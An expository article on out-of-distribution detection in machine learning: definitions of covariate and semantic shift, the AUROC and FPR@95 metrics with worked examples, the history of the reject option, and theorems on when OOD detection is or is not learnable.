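# Can a machine learning system tell when it has left familiar ground? The learnability and record of out-of-distribution detection

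## What counts as out of distribution, and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data used to train and test a machine learning model. The task exists because most classifiers cannot decline an input. For example, a neural network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because those are its only possible outputs. It may also assign that label a high probability, because an aeroplane can happen to contain some of the features that separate cats from dogs (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). Anyone looking at the photograph can tell that the label is worthless. The hard question is whether anything computable from the network and its training data would reveal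 this when nobody is looking at the photograph.

### Distributions and shifts

A *distribution* here is a probability rule over pairs of an input X (such as an image's pixels) and its correct label Y (such as "cat"). Training data are a sample from one such rule, P(X, Y). New inputs from the same rule are *in-distribution* (ID), and inputs from a different rule are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space where it can produce data.

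An input can be OOD and still lie inside the support of the training distribution. Suppose one hospital treats mostly old patients and another treats mostly young ones. A scan of a thirty-year-old could have come from either, and the scan alone can't show which. Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, but a detector receives only the input.

Researchers usually sort distribution shifts into two kinds. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on images that show dogs only on grass, then tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog". Under *semantic shift*, the test inputs belong to classes absent from training.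 If a cat-and-dog classifier is given an image of a fox, for example, none of its possible outputs is correct.

Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in the labels that occur, P(Y), with new classes in mind. Tamang and colleagues define it as any change in P(Y|X), even if P(X) is unchanged. This includes cases where the same inputs acquire new correct labels, such as when a company rewrites its definition of spam. A detector that reads only inputs cannot detect that kind of change. Most of the detection literature studies the narrower case of new classes.

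Semantic shift also comes in degrees. For a classifier of dog breeds, a new breed is *near-OOD* and a photograph of a street number is *far-OOD*. The boundary is a matter of judgement; Li and colleagues require only that near-OOD inputs be "similar in some way" to the familiar ones.

### Neighbouring problems

The best response to the dog in the raincoat is "dog". Answering correctly despite the shift is called *OOD generalisation*, and a detector that raised an alarm here would just be a nuisance. This is why Yang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the main concern of detection, and why they also define the task as finding inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". "Want" here refers to the developers' preferences. In medical imaging, they may prefer a system that refuses everything outside its exact training conditions, even where the correct diagnosis hasn't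 changed. Statistics alone therefore can't determine what should count as OOD, because someone has to decide which changes the model should handle.

An outlier can still be in distribution. If hairless cats appear occasionally in the training distribution, a hairless cat is a rare ID input, and seeing one is no evidence that the distribution has shifted. Outlier detectors also usually work under different conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, they typically receive a whole dataset at once, for instance to clean it, and the majority of that dataset defines what is normal. An OOD detector has to classify inputs that arrive after training.

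The distinction people most often blur is between detecting OOD inputs and predicting the model's own errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) separates the question of whether the classifier will get an example wrong from the question of whether the example comes from a different distribution. The classifier may well misclassify a badly blurred cat, which is ID, and correctly classify the dog in the raincoat, which is OOD.

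Work on classifiers that may decline to answer makes a similar distinction. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in regions where the model can't recover the right answer (often because the classes overlap), from *novelty rejection*, for inputs too unlike anything in the training set. More training data may solve the problem of novelty, but it doesn't help with ambiguity if the classes produce identical-looking inputs.

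### A score and a threshold

For nearly all detectors, the developers choose a *score*, a number computed for each input, and a *threshold*, the cut-off for flagging an input as OOD. Here, higher scores mean "more familiar", so the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. The developers usually have no sample of the OOD inputs the detector will encounter, so they set the threshold using ID data held back from training, for example at the value that 95% of those inputs reach. They then know that the false-alarm rate will be 5% as long as the familiar inputs stay as they were, but they don't know how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

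To compare detectors, researchers collect some OOD examples and score them alongside in-distribution ones. Here is an invented list of ten inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, sorted by score.

| Input | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | ID | 0.98 |
| Spaniel | ID | 0.95 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.92 |
| Black cat | ID | 0.90 |
| Poodle | ID | 0.85 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.70 |
| Blurred cat | ID | 0.60 |
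| Teapot | OOD | 0.50 |
| Lorry | OOD | 0.40 |
| Street number | OOD | 0.20 |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Five ID and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. The tabby and the spaniel each outscore all five OOD inputs. The black cat and the poodle each outscore four, all but the fox, and the blurred cat outscores three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

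*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is a missed OOD input. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all five, because four would be only 80%. The threshold therefore drops to 0.60, and the detector also accepts the fox and the aeroplane, which makes the FPR@95 two out of five, or 40%.

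AUROC and FPR@95 can change by very different amounts. If the blurred cat had scored 0.30 instead of 0.60, AUROC would fall modestly, to 19 of 25, or 0.76. But the threshold would have to drop to 0.30 to accept the cat, which would mean also accepting the teapot and the lorry, and FPR@95 would double to 80%. FPR@95 changes more because it depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs, while AUROC averages over every possible threshold.

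Neither metric reflects how common OOD inputs are, which matters a lot in deployment. If a detector with an FPR@95 of 5%, which would be excellent, receives 10,000 inputs of which ten are OOD, it will catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 500 familiar inputs, so roughly one alarm in fifty will be real. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions.

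One of their experiments shows that the same score can perform very differently at error prediction and OOD detection. They trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, and used the probability of its top answer as the score. That score separated the tagger's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96. It separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, and from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style, with only 0.61. Whether the weblog figure is a concern depends on how often the tagger makes mistakes on weblogs.

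### What it would mean to learn detection

Benchmarks measure a detector on OOD examples that someone has collected. Theorists want a guarantee that covers a whole range of possible OOD inputs, and they borrow the framework from ordinary classification. A classification problem is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough data, has a high probability of getting within any chosen margin of the best achievable error.

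Whether that is possible depends on how rich a class of classifiers the algorithm chooses from. The *VC dimension* measures this richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For two-class problems, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability whatever the distribution.

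Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the definition. At test time inputs come from a mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution, in unknown proportions, and all OOD inputs count as one extra class. The algorithm A receives a training sample S of n labelled examples, every one of them ID. Detection is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

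where R is the expected loss on the mixture D, the second term is the lowest loss that any classifier h in the class can reach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The bound must hold for every D in a stated *domain space*, the set of pairs of ID and OOD distributions that the detector has to handle. Fang and colleagues give a parallel definition with AUROC in place of loss.

Most of the difficulty arises because two domains can have the same ID distribution but different OOD distributions. A learner then cannot tell them apart from the training data, even though the best detector may differ between them. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how large a domain space the learner must handle.

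### From the reject option to deep learning

The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is older than most of machine learning. Chow (1957), working at the Burroughs Corporation, developed it in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. The work had a practical application in machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the modern form of the rule, which is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold.

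Chow's machine was meant to reject an input "if the data are ambiguous", and Chow derived the rule by assuming that the list of characters and the statistics of the noise were known. The rule therefore covers a smudged 3 that might be an 8, but not a letter from another alphabet.

Work on novelty developed separately, and Hendrickx and colleagues cite research from 1985 on rejecting inputs unlike the training set. In 1994 Christopher Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks and proposed a way to measure how novel an input is. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, criticised computer vision because almost all its experiments were "closed set", with every test class known at training time. They formalised the *open-set* alternative, in which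 unknown classes can appear.

Distributional shift became a listed safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016). Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on a new distribution and gives some sign when it performs badly. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that learned to clean factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. They worried most about silent failure, including failure of safety checks that rely on trained models. They also noted that detection might succeed where generalisation is hopeless, because on a completely unfamiliar distribution a system need only output a large estimate of its own error.

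Hendrycks and Gimpel published their baseline a few months later, and Yang and colleagues date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. Progress on the early benchmarks was fast. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN, which cut the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold from 34.7% to 4.3% in the paper's main comparison. OOD detection developed largely separately from open-set recognition, although Yang and colleagues say the two address the same problem. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as familiar and entirely different ones as unfamiliar, which can make the test easier.

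Researchers now disagree about much more than which score works best. Some hold that detection is impossible without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and others that it is learnable under assumptions that real applications meet. Fang and colleagues have proved theorems that support both views. Among people who build detectors, some rely on the classifier's confidence, some on how probable the input is under a model of the data, and some on the input's distance from the training data in *feature space*, the space of the network's internal activations. Li and colleagues think such detectors are designed to answer the wrong question. Two other proposals are mainly about what a system should do when in doubt. In one, it abstains, using unlabelled test data to obtain a guarantee. In the other, it asks for help when mistakes cannot be undone.

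The evidence is disputed on four points: whether large-scale pretraining has solved near-OOD detection, whether a good benchmark score predicts the detection of something nobody foresaw, how well language models and the monitors that developers attach to them detect unfamiliar input, and whether correct warnings in deployed systems come early enough to act on.

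## The view that detection is impossible without assumptions about the unfamiliar

Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability is demanding because it requires one algorithm to cope with every domain in the domain space after training on ID data alone. They prove that, for several broad domain spaces, no algorithm can do this. Most of their proofs rest on one observation about how risk depends on the share of OOD inputs.

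### The linear condition

For a classifier h, write R^in(h) for its expected loss on ID inputs and R^out(h) for its expected loss on OOD inputs. When a share α of the inputs are OOD, its total risk is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Since nobody can tell the algorithm what α will be, Fang and colleagues concentrate on domain spaces that contain every possible mixture of any pair they contain. For these spaces, their definition of learnability is equivalent to a stricter-looking one, in which one algorithm A and one shrinking bound ε(n) must serve for all values of α at once:

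$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

Now hold the two distributions fixed and vary only α. The training sample S comes from the ID distribution alone, so α has no effect on what the algorithm outputs. Its expected ID risk is one number and its expected OOD risk is another, and a plot of its total expected risk against α is a straight line. The line may move as the sample grows, but a limit of straight lines is still straight. If detection is learnable, that limit must equal the best achievable risk at every α, so the best achievable risk must itself be a straight line:

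$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

This is the *linear condition*. The left side is never smaller than the right, because the right side lets a different classifier handle each kind of input. The two are equal only if a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk. If no classifier can do both, the best compromise depends on α, which the algorithm cannot determine.

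When the domain space contains just one pair of distributions, the linear condition is also sufficient. The proof uses an algorithm that ignores its training data and outputs a classifier prepared in advance for that pair. This approach does not work when there are many possible pairs, and the condition is then necessary but not sufficient.

### When the distributions overlap

Suppose ID inputs are uniform on the interval [0, 2], OOD inputs are uniform on [1, 3], there is one familiar class, and every mistake has a loss of 1. A classifier that accepts everything has an ID risk of zero, and one that flags everything has an OOD risk of zero, so the linear condition requires the best mixed risk to be zero at every α.

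No classifier achieves that, because an input between 1 and 2 could have come from either source. Half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs fall there, so accepting inputs in that region gives an error of α/2, and flagging them gives an error of (1−α)/2. Inputs elsewhere on the line can be classified without error.

| OOD share α | Cost of accepting [1, 2] | Cost of flagging [1, 2] | Best achievable risk |
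|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Accepting inputs in the overlap is the better choice only when α, the share of inputs that are OOD, is below one half. Even an algorithm that knew both distributions exactly could not choose correctly without knowing α. Accepting only a fraction p of the overlap doesn't solve the problem, because the excess risk is then (1−p)/2 when there are no OOD inputs and close to p/2 when nearly all inputs are OOD. One of these is at least 0.25 whatever p is, and more training data won't change this.

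The proof of the impossibility theorem for the space of all domains uses an overlap of a single point. This point, x, can be any input that one available classifier accepts and another flags, and the ID and OOD distributions both always produce it. Either risk can be zero, but the two can't be zero together, because no classifier can both accept x and flag it. Detection is therefore unlearnable in this space for any class containing two classifiers that disagree in this way on even one input.

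This theorem alone is not very alarming, since nobody expects a detector to sort identical inputs by origin. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remark that trying to do so makes little sense. They also point out that overlap need not prevent learning if the algorithm receives α in advance. In the example, an algorithm given α = 0.1 should accept the whole overlap, which gives the lowest possible risk, 0.05.

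A more radical response is to change the definition of OOD. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a detector, argues that the choice of OOD distribution shouldn't determine whether an input counts as OOD, because that choice doesn't affect the classifier's prediction for the input. It instead defines an input as OOD if it lies outside the support of the ID distribution. An input that the training distribution could have produced is then never OOD, which removes the overlap problem.

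Switching the metric to AUROC, which doesn't depend on α, helps less than one might hope. Fang and colleagues' 2022 conference paper dealt mainly with risk, and they added a parallel theory for AUROC in 2024. Under AUROC, there is no conflict for the pair of intervals above. Ranking [0, 1] as most familiar, then [1, 2], then the rest gives an AUROC of 0.875 at any α.

The conflict comes back once the OOD distribution can vary. Suppose OOD inputs could also be uniform on [−1, 1]. The best ranking for that case puts [1, 2] on top and again reaches an AUROC of 0.875. The ID data are the same in both cases, so a learner can't use them to tell which ranking is better. A ranking's average AUROC over the two cases equals its AUROC against an even mixture of the two OOD distributions, which can't exceed 0.75. Every ranking therefore falls at least 0.125 below the best possible AUROC in at least one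 case. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability under AUROC fails in the space of all domains whenever two available ranking functions put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

### When the supports are disjoint

When the ID and OOD supports never overlap, a perfect detector exists in principle for every domain. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still unlearnable if three conditions hold: the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (counting all the familiar labels as one), at least one classifier in the class flags each input as OOD, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in the class can accept as ID. Feed-forward neural networks with the usual activation functions generally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

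For example, suppose each classifier accepts one interval of the line and flags everything else. The VC dimension of this class is 2, because no interval contains 1 and 3 without also containing 2. Let the ID distribution produce 1 and 3 equally often, and let the OOD distribution always produce 2. A wide interval has zero ID risk, and an interval far away has zero OOD risk, but no interval has both. Accepting all three points gives a risk of α, while accepting only the point 1 gives a risk of (1−α)/2. The first choice is better when α is below one third and the second when it is above, so the linear condition fails even though the supports are well separated.

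The same idea works for any class with a finite VC dimension v. On any v + 1 points, the class lacks at least one pattern of accepting and flagging. The construction uses v + 1 points that a single classifier in the class accepts. The ID distribution produces the points that the missing pattern accepts, and the OOD distribution produces those that it flags. (If the pattern flags all of them, the ID distribution can be placed elsewhere.) Some classifier accepts all the ID points, and for each OOD point, some classifier flags it, but no single classifier accepts all the ID points and flags all the OOD points. A version of the linear condition with a separate weight for each OOD point then fails.

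Finite VC dimension is enough in ordinary classification because, given enough labelled examples, it keeps every classifier's training error close to its true error. An algorithm can then safely pick the classifier with the lowest training error, even if no classifier in the class is perfect. In OOD detection, the training set gives a good estimate of every classifier's ID risk but no estimate of its OOD risk, so a classifier that accepts every input can have zero training error. Restricting the class to simple classifiers protects against overfitting in ordinary learning, but here it forces compromises between ID and OOD risk, and the training data can't show which compromise is best.

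The AUROC version of the result applies even when the number of possible inputs is finite. If the ranking functions can place any chosen input below all the others, learning fails once there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the ranking functions can make. Even if d is one billion, this threshold is less than a trillion, while there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

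### When the sample can be as large as needed

The argument from finite VC dimension depends on the classifiers being too simple, so a richer class might avoid the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri remove that limitation by letting the algorithm accept any subset of the input space, and they also give it the value of α. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one sample size achieves a given accuracy on every domain, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the algorithm may keep drawing examples for as long as the distribution requires, provided it eventually stops.

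Disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. For every algorithm, there is a domain on which its expected risk is at least α(1−α).

1. Let the ID distribution be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose the algorithm stops after M examples, say a thousand.
2. Now cut a tiny gap out of the interval, move the missing probability to a distant point, 3, and let the OOD distribution always produce one point y inside the gap. If the gap is a millionth wide, a thousand examples from the original distribution miss it with a probability of about 99.9%. The training data are then just what they would have been without the gap.
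3. If the algorithm accepts y, it accepts every OOD input, which costs α. To keep its expected risk down to some level λ, it can accept y with a probability of at most about λ/α.
4. The gap could be anywhere, so this limit applies to every point of the interval. On average, the algorithm accepts at most a fraction λ/α of [0, 1].
5. If there was no gap after all, everything in the interval is familiar, and flagging the remainder costs at least (1−α)(1−λ/α). So λ must be at least that large, which rearranges to λ ≥ α(1−α).

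Drawing more examples doesn't help, because the larger sample would also fail if the gap were narrower. The bound is also high. When α is 0.1, it is 0.09, close to the 0.10 risk of accepting every input.

This construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense and, for each domain, contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on both ID and OOD inputs. In Garov and Chaudhuri's domains, the OOD distribution always produces a single point. The classifiers that accept the whole line except for one point therefore include a perfect detector for every domain, and their VC dimension is 1. (Garov and Chaudhuri define the class on [0, 1], which leaves out the point 3, but using the whole line fixes this.) Both conditions hold, and ID and OOD risk don't conflict in any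 domain. Detection is still unlearnable because the training data don't determine which domain the algorithm is in.

Garov and Chaudhuri also adapt the No Free Lunch theorem, which in ordinary learning theory rules out learning a class of infinite VC dimension. They define the VC dimension of a domain space as the largest number of points that its domains can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way. If this number is infinite and probability can be spread in any way within each support, uniform learning is impossible.

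The proof is a counting argument. Suppose an algorithm uses N training examples. Take 3N points that the domain space can divide in every way, choose 2N of them at random to be the familiar ones, all equally likely, and make the other N unfamiliar. The training set covers at most N of the familiar points, so at least N remain unseen, and the algorithm has no way to tell these from the N unfamiliar ones. Accepting all the unseen points gives a risk of α, and flagging them all gives a risk of at least (1−α)/2, so the expected risk is at least the smaller of α and (1−α)/2.

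For any α up to one third, the smaller number is α, which is also the risk of accepting everything. So no detector trained on a fixed number of examples is guaranteed to do better over such a domain space than having no detector.

These impossibility results still hold under some natural-sounding assumptions. One is that every OOD input is at least some distance τ from the ID support. Points spaced 2τ apart along a line can still be ID or OOD in any combination, so no fixed sample size is enough. However, an algorithm that can keep sampling succeeds.

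Another possible assumption is that the ID support is convex, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that in two or more dimensions, even non-uniform learning can fail when the ID support is convex and disjoint from the OOD support. Convexity does let a detector safely accept the convex hull of its training data (the smallest convex region containing them), because anything that lies between familiar inputs is also familiar. However, the hull can exclude most familiar inputs. For example, if a distribution on a disc puts nearly all its probability on the rim, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside the disc that misses almost all of the rim.

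### How much the worst case matters

These theorems rule out a universal detector, meaning one algorithm that uses only ID data and approaches the best possible performance on every pair in a very broad domain space. Fang and colleagues conclude that different scenarios need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri's results show that every algorithm fails on some domain, but another algorithm may do perfectly well on that domain. The results therefore don't rule out a good detector of street numbers for a dog-breed classifier. A restricted family of shifts may also exclude the domains that the proofs need. The proof with the gap, for example, requires familiar distributions with arbitrarily narrow holes and OOD inputs that land exactly in them. A limit on how sharply probability density can change excludes that combination, and some of the positive results rely on such a limit.

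The theorems are more worrying for near-OOD detection. Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlapping distributions, in which case their impossibility results could apply directly. They call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question.

Calling detection unlearnable also doesn't mean that detectors are useless. Learnability requires the excess risk to vanish as the sample grows, so a detector whose excess risk stayed at 1% however large the sample would not meet the definition, even though many developers would gladly use it. Garov and Chaudhuri's lower bounds are much larger than 1% for most values of α, but they hold only for the worst domain.

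Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors do better in practice than in theory partly because the theory lets an adversary choose the domain, while benchmarks have no adversary. They suggest studying average-case risk instead. That seems sensible, but calculating an average requires assigning a probability to each kind of unfamiliar situation, which is itself an assumption about the unfamiliar. A low average risk would also be little reassurance when someone is deliberately searching for inputs that the detector accepts. They also suggest giving the algorithm a batch of unlabelled test inputs, from which it could estimate α. A theory called PQ learning uses unlabelled test data in a similar way.

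### Assumptions about the familiar region

The assumption that makes learning possible doesn't have to be about the unfamiliar inputs. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study an older problem, in which an algorithm receives only positive examples of a concept but must also classify negatives correctly. They point out that OOD detection with one familiar class has this form. They assume that the true familiar region belongs to a given class H of candidate regions, but allow any distribution of negatives outside that region.

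Even this isn't enough when H merely has a finite VC dimension. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, have VC dimension 3. They are easy to learn from labelled examples on both sides of the line, but with examples from only one side, the same difficulty arises as with the disc. If the positive examples lie around a circle, a line can cut off any small arc between neighbouring examples, so the algorithm can't determine whether that arc is familiar.

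An older theorem, which Ben-David and colleagues trace to work by Gereb-Graus in 1989, gives the exact requirement when the algorithm may output any region. The class of all finite intersections of regions in H must have a finite VC dimension. Half-planes don't meet this requirement, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides and so have infinite VC dimension.

Ben-David and colleagues settle the case in which the algorithm must output a member of H. Two conditions are together necessary and sufficient. The first is that H has finite VC dimension. The second concerns the candidate regions that contain all the training examples. Points that belong to every one of these regions are certainly familiar. The algorithm must be able to choose at random from a limited list of these regions in such a way that any other given point rarely falls inside the chosen one. The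 length of the list may depend on how rarely this must happen, but not on the training examples.

One of their examples is a class made up of the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every whole number i from 3 upwards. After a training sample containing only 1s and 2s, many of each, the cautious answer would be {1, 2}, but that set isn't in the class. The algorithm instead outputs {1, 2, i}, with i drawn at random from N possibilities. It then accepts any particular unfamiliar number with probability at most 1/N, and increasing N makes that probability arbitrarily small.

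Developers can have a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input if they know enough about the shape of the familiar region. But for photographs of cats and dogs, for example, nobody can write down a suitable list of candidate regions and be sure that the true one is on it.

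## The view that detection is learnable under realistic assumptions

Theorists can prove guarantees for detection if they assume away the pairs of distributions that the impossibility proofs rely on. Some of these guarantees hold only with an extremely large amount of data, and others require knowledge that a developer is unlikely to have.

### One classifier for every kind of unfamiliar input

The simplest positive result from Fang and colleagues assumes a finite set of possible inputs, one familiar class, and no overlap between the ID and OOD supports. It also assumes that the available classifiers include one that accepts every input and, for each input, one that flags it. Detection is then learnable if and only if the available classifiers include every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and flagged, except perhaps the one that flags everything. Large enough fully connected neural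 networks meet this condition, as do detectors that apply a threshold to such a network's confidence.

Digital images are finite in number, so the theorem applies to them, but its guarantee has little practical value. The counting argument behind Garov and Chaudhuri's No Free Lunch theorem also works in a finite space. If the number of training examples is less than a third of the number of possible inputs, and at most a third of test inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk than accepting every input. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, such a guarantee would require more than 10^235 training examples.

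A second result replaces the finite input space with a finite list of possible ID distributions, each of which may come with any number of OOD distributions. Here Fang and colleagues find an exact requirement, the *compatibility condition*. For each ID distribution and each margin ε > 0, there must be a single classifier h in the class such that

$$R^{\text{in}}(h) \le \inf_{h'} R^{\text{in}}(h') + \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R^{\text{out}}(h) \le \inf_{h'} R^{\text{out}}(h') + \epsilon$$

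for every OOD distribution that can accompany that ID distribution. For a dog-breed classifier, this means that one and the same classifier must be nearly the best available at naming familiar breeds, at flagging street numbers, at flagging foxes and at flagging new breeds. The linear condition is weaker, because it allows a different classifier for each kind of OOD input.

If the input space is bounded, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learnability, and the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. A finite list of distributions helps because the algorithm can compare its sample with each one, pick the one that fits, and output a classifier prepared in advance for that distribution. This can fail with an infinite list, as in the example of the interval with a tiny gap. Compatibility holds there if the class contains all subsets of the line, but no finite sample is enough to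 locate the gap.

Fang and colleagues argue that a finite list is realistic because researchers only ever have finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This isn't very convincing, because a dataset is a sample from an unknown distribution, while the algorithm just described requires the distributions themselves. The theorem establishes that a good algorithm exists, but not how to build it.

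The third result assumes that ID and OOD inputs together cover a known region fairly evenly. The density of an equal mixture of the two, relative to a fixed reference measure, must lie between 1/b and b throughout the region. If the hypothesis class also contains a perfect classifier for each domain and has a finite Natarajan dimension (the multiclass counterpart of VC dimension), detection is learnable at the same rate as before.

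This assumption helps because it makes the volume of the accepted region informative about errors on OOD inputs. With one familiar class, an algorithm can choose the classifier that accepts the smallest volume while still accepting all the training examples. If that classifier misses a share ε of familiar inputs, it accepts at most a share b²ε of OOD inputs. But b could be huge. If b is 1,000, this bound guarantees that the classifier accepts at most 1% of OOD inputs only if it misses at most one familiar input in 100 million. And b is far larger than 1,000 if the OOD inputs are all images of street numbers, because these occupy a tiny part of the space of images.

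### Which assumptions give which guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri make assumptions about geometry and smoothness instead. They sort their results into uniform and non-uniform guarantees. A uniform guarantee lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size before collecting any data, while a non-uniform one requires the algorithm to determine when to stop.

| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
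|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If the ID support also has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and the ID or OOD density is Hölder continuous | Yes | If the ID support also has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

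A density f is *Hölder continuous* if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for some constants C and γ, which limits how sharply it can rise or fall. The developer must know these constants, the gap τ, and any bound on the diameter. The developer does not need to know the share of OOD inputs here, because Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this knowledge does not affect learnability when a perfect detector exists for every domain.

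Most of the positive results use some version of one cautious procedure:

1. Draw a sample of familiar inputs.
2. Consider every domain in the domain space whose ID support contains the whole sample.
3. For each of these domains, mark the region where its OOD distribution can produce inputs.
4. Accept only the points that remain unmarked in every case.

As long as the true domain belongs to the domain space, the procedure never accepts an OOD input. With a guaranteed gap, it accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. When the ID support is convex, it accepts the convex hull of the sample.

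The procedure also gives the algorithm a stopping rule. Training data normally give no estimate of the OOD risk, but here that risk is zero by construction. The only remaining error is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, which the algorithm can measure on fresh ID examples. If a detector accepts 459 fresh examples in a row, for example, then with 99% confidence it flags at most 1% of familiar inputs. If the detector fails the test, the algorithm draws more data and tries again, making the test slightly stricter each time to account for the repeated attempts.

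Smoothness can replace a gap between the supports. If the ID density is Hölder continuous and the supports are disjoint, the ID density must be zero at every OOD point and at most Cτ^γ within a distance τ of one. Any point with a higher density is therefore more than τ from every OOD input, so the algorithm divides space into small cells and accepts those with enough training examples. If the OOD density is smooth instead, OOD inputs must be rare near any ID point, and a single example is enough to accept a cell. This is one of the few results that permit near-OOD inputs, since the two supports can be arbitrarily close.

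For convex supports, requiring a density rules out a distribution on a disc that puts nearly all its probability exactly on the rim, because the rim has no area. A distribution with a density can still concentrate in an arbitrarily thin band beside the rim. The thinner the band, the more examples the convex hull needs, so the guarantee is only non-uniform, meaning that the number of examples required depends on the distribution.

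### The cost in high dimensions

The uniform guarantee for a gap τ requires a training example near almost every part of the familiar region. If that region fills a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, dividing the cube into cells of side 0.1 gives 10^d cells, or 100 in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty.

The proof by Garov and Chaudhuri needs even smaller cells. One example must cover its whole cell, so the cell's diagonal can't exceed τ and its side can't exceed τ/√d. If this produces M cells, about (M/ε) ln(M/δ) examples are enough to keep the share of flagged familiar inputs below ε with probability 1 − δ. In the last column below, ε and δ are both 1%.

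| Dimensions | Cells of side 0.1 | Cells in the proof | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 225 | 225,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 6.4 million | 13 billion |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 10^33 | about 10^37 |

Garov and Chaudhuri describe this sample size as polynomial, but it is polynomial in 1/ε and not in the dimension. A better algorithm could improve on the last column, but not by enough to matter. The cube can hold 10^d points that are all more than 0.1 apart, and any division of those points into familiar and unfamiliar keeps the required gap between the two groups. By the counting argument, about 3 × 10^19 examples in twenty dimensions are too few to guarantee doing better than accepting everything, again if at most a third of inputs are OOD.

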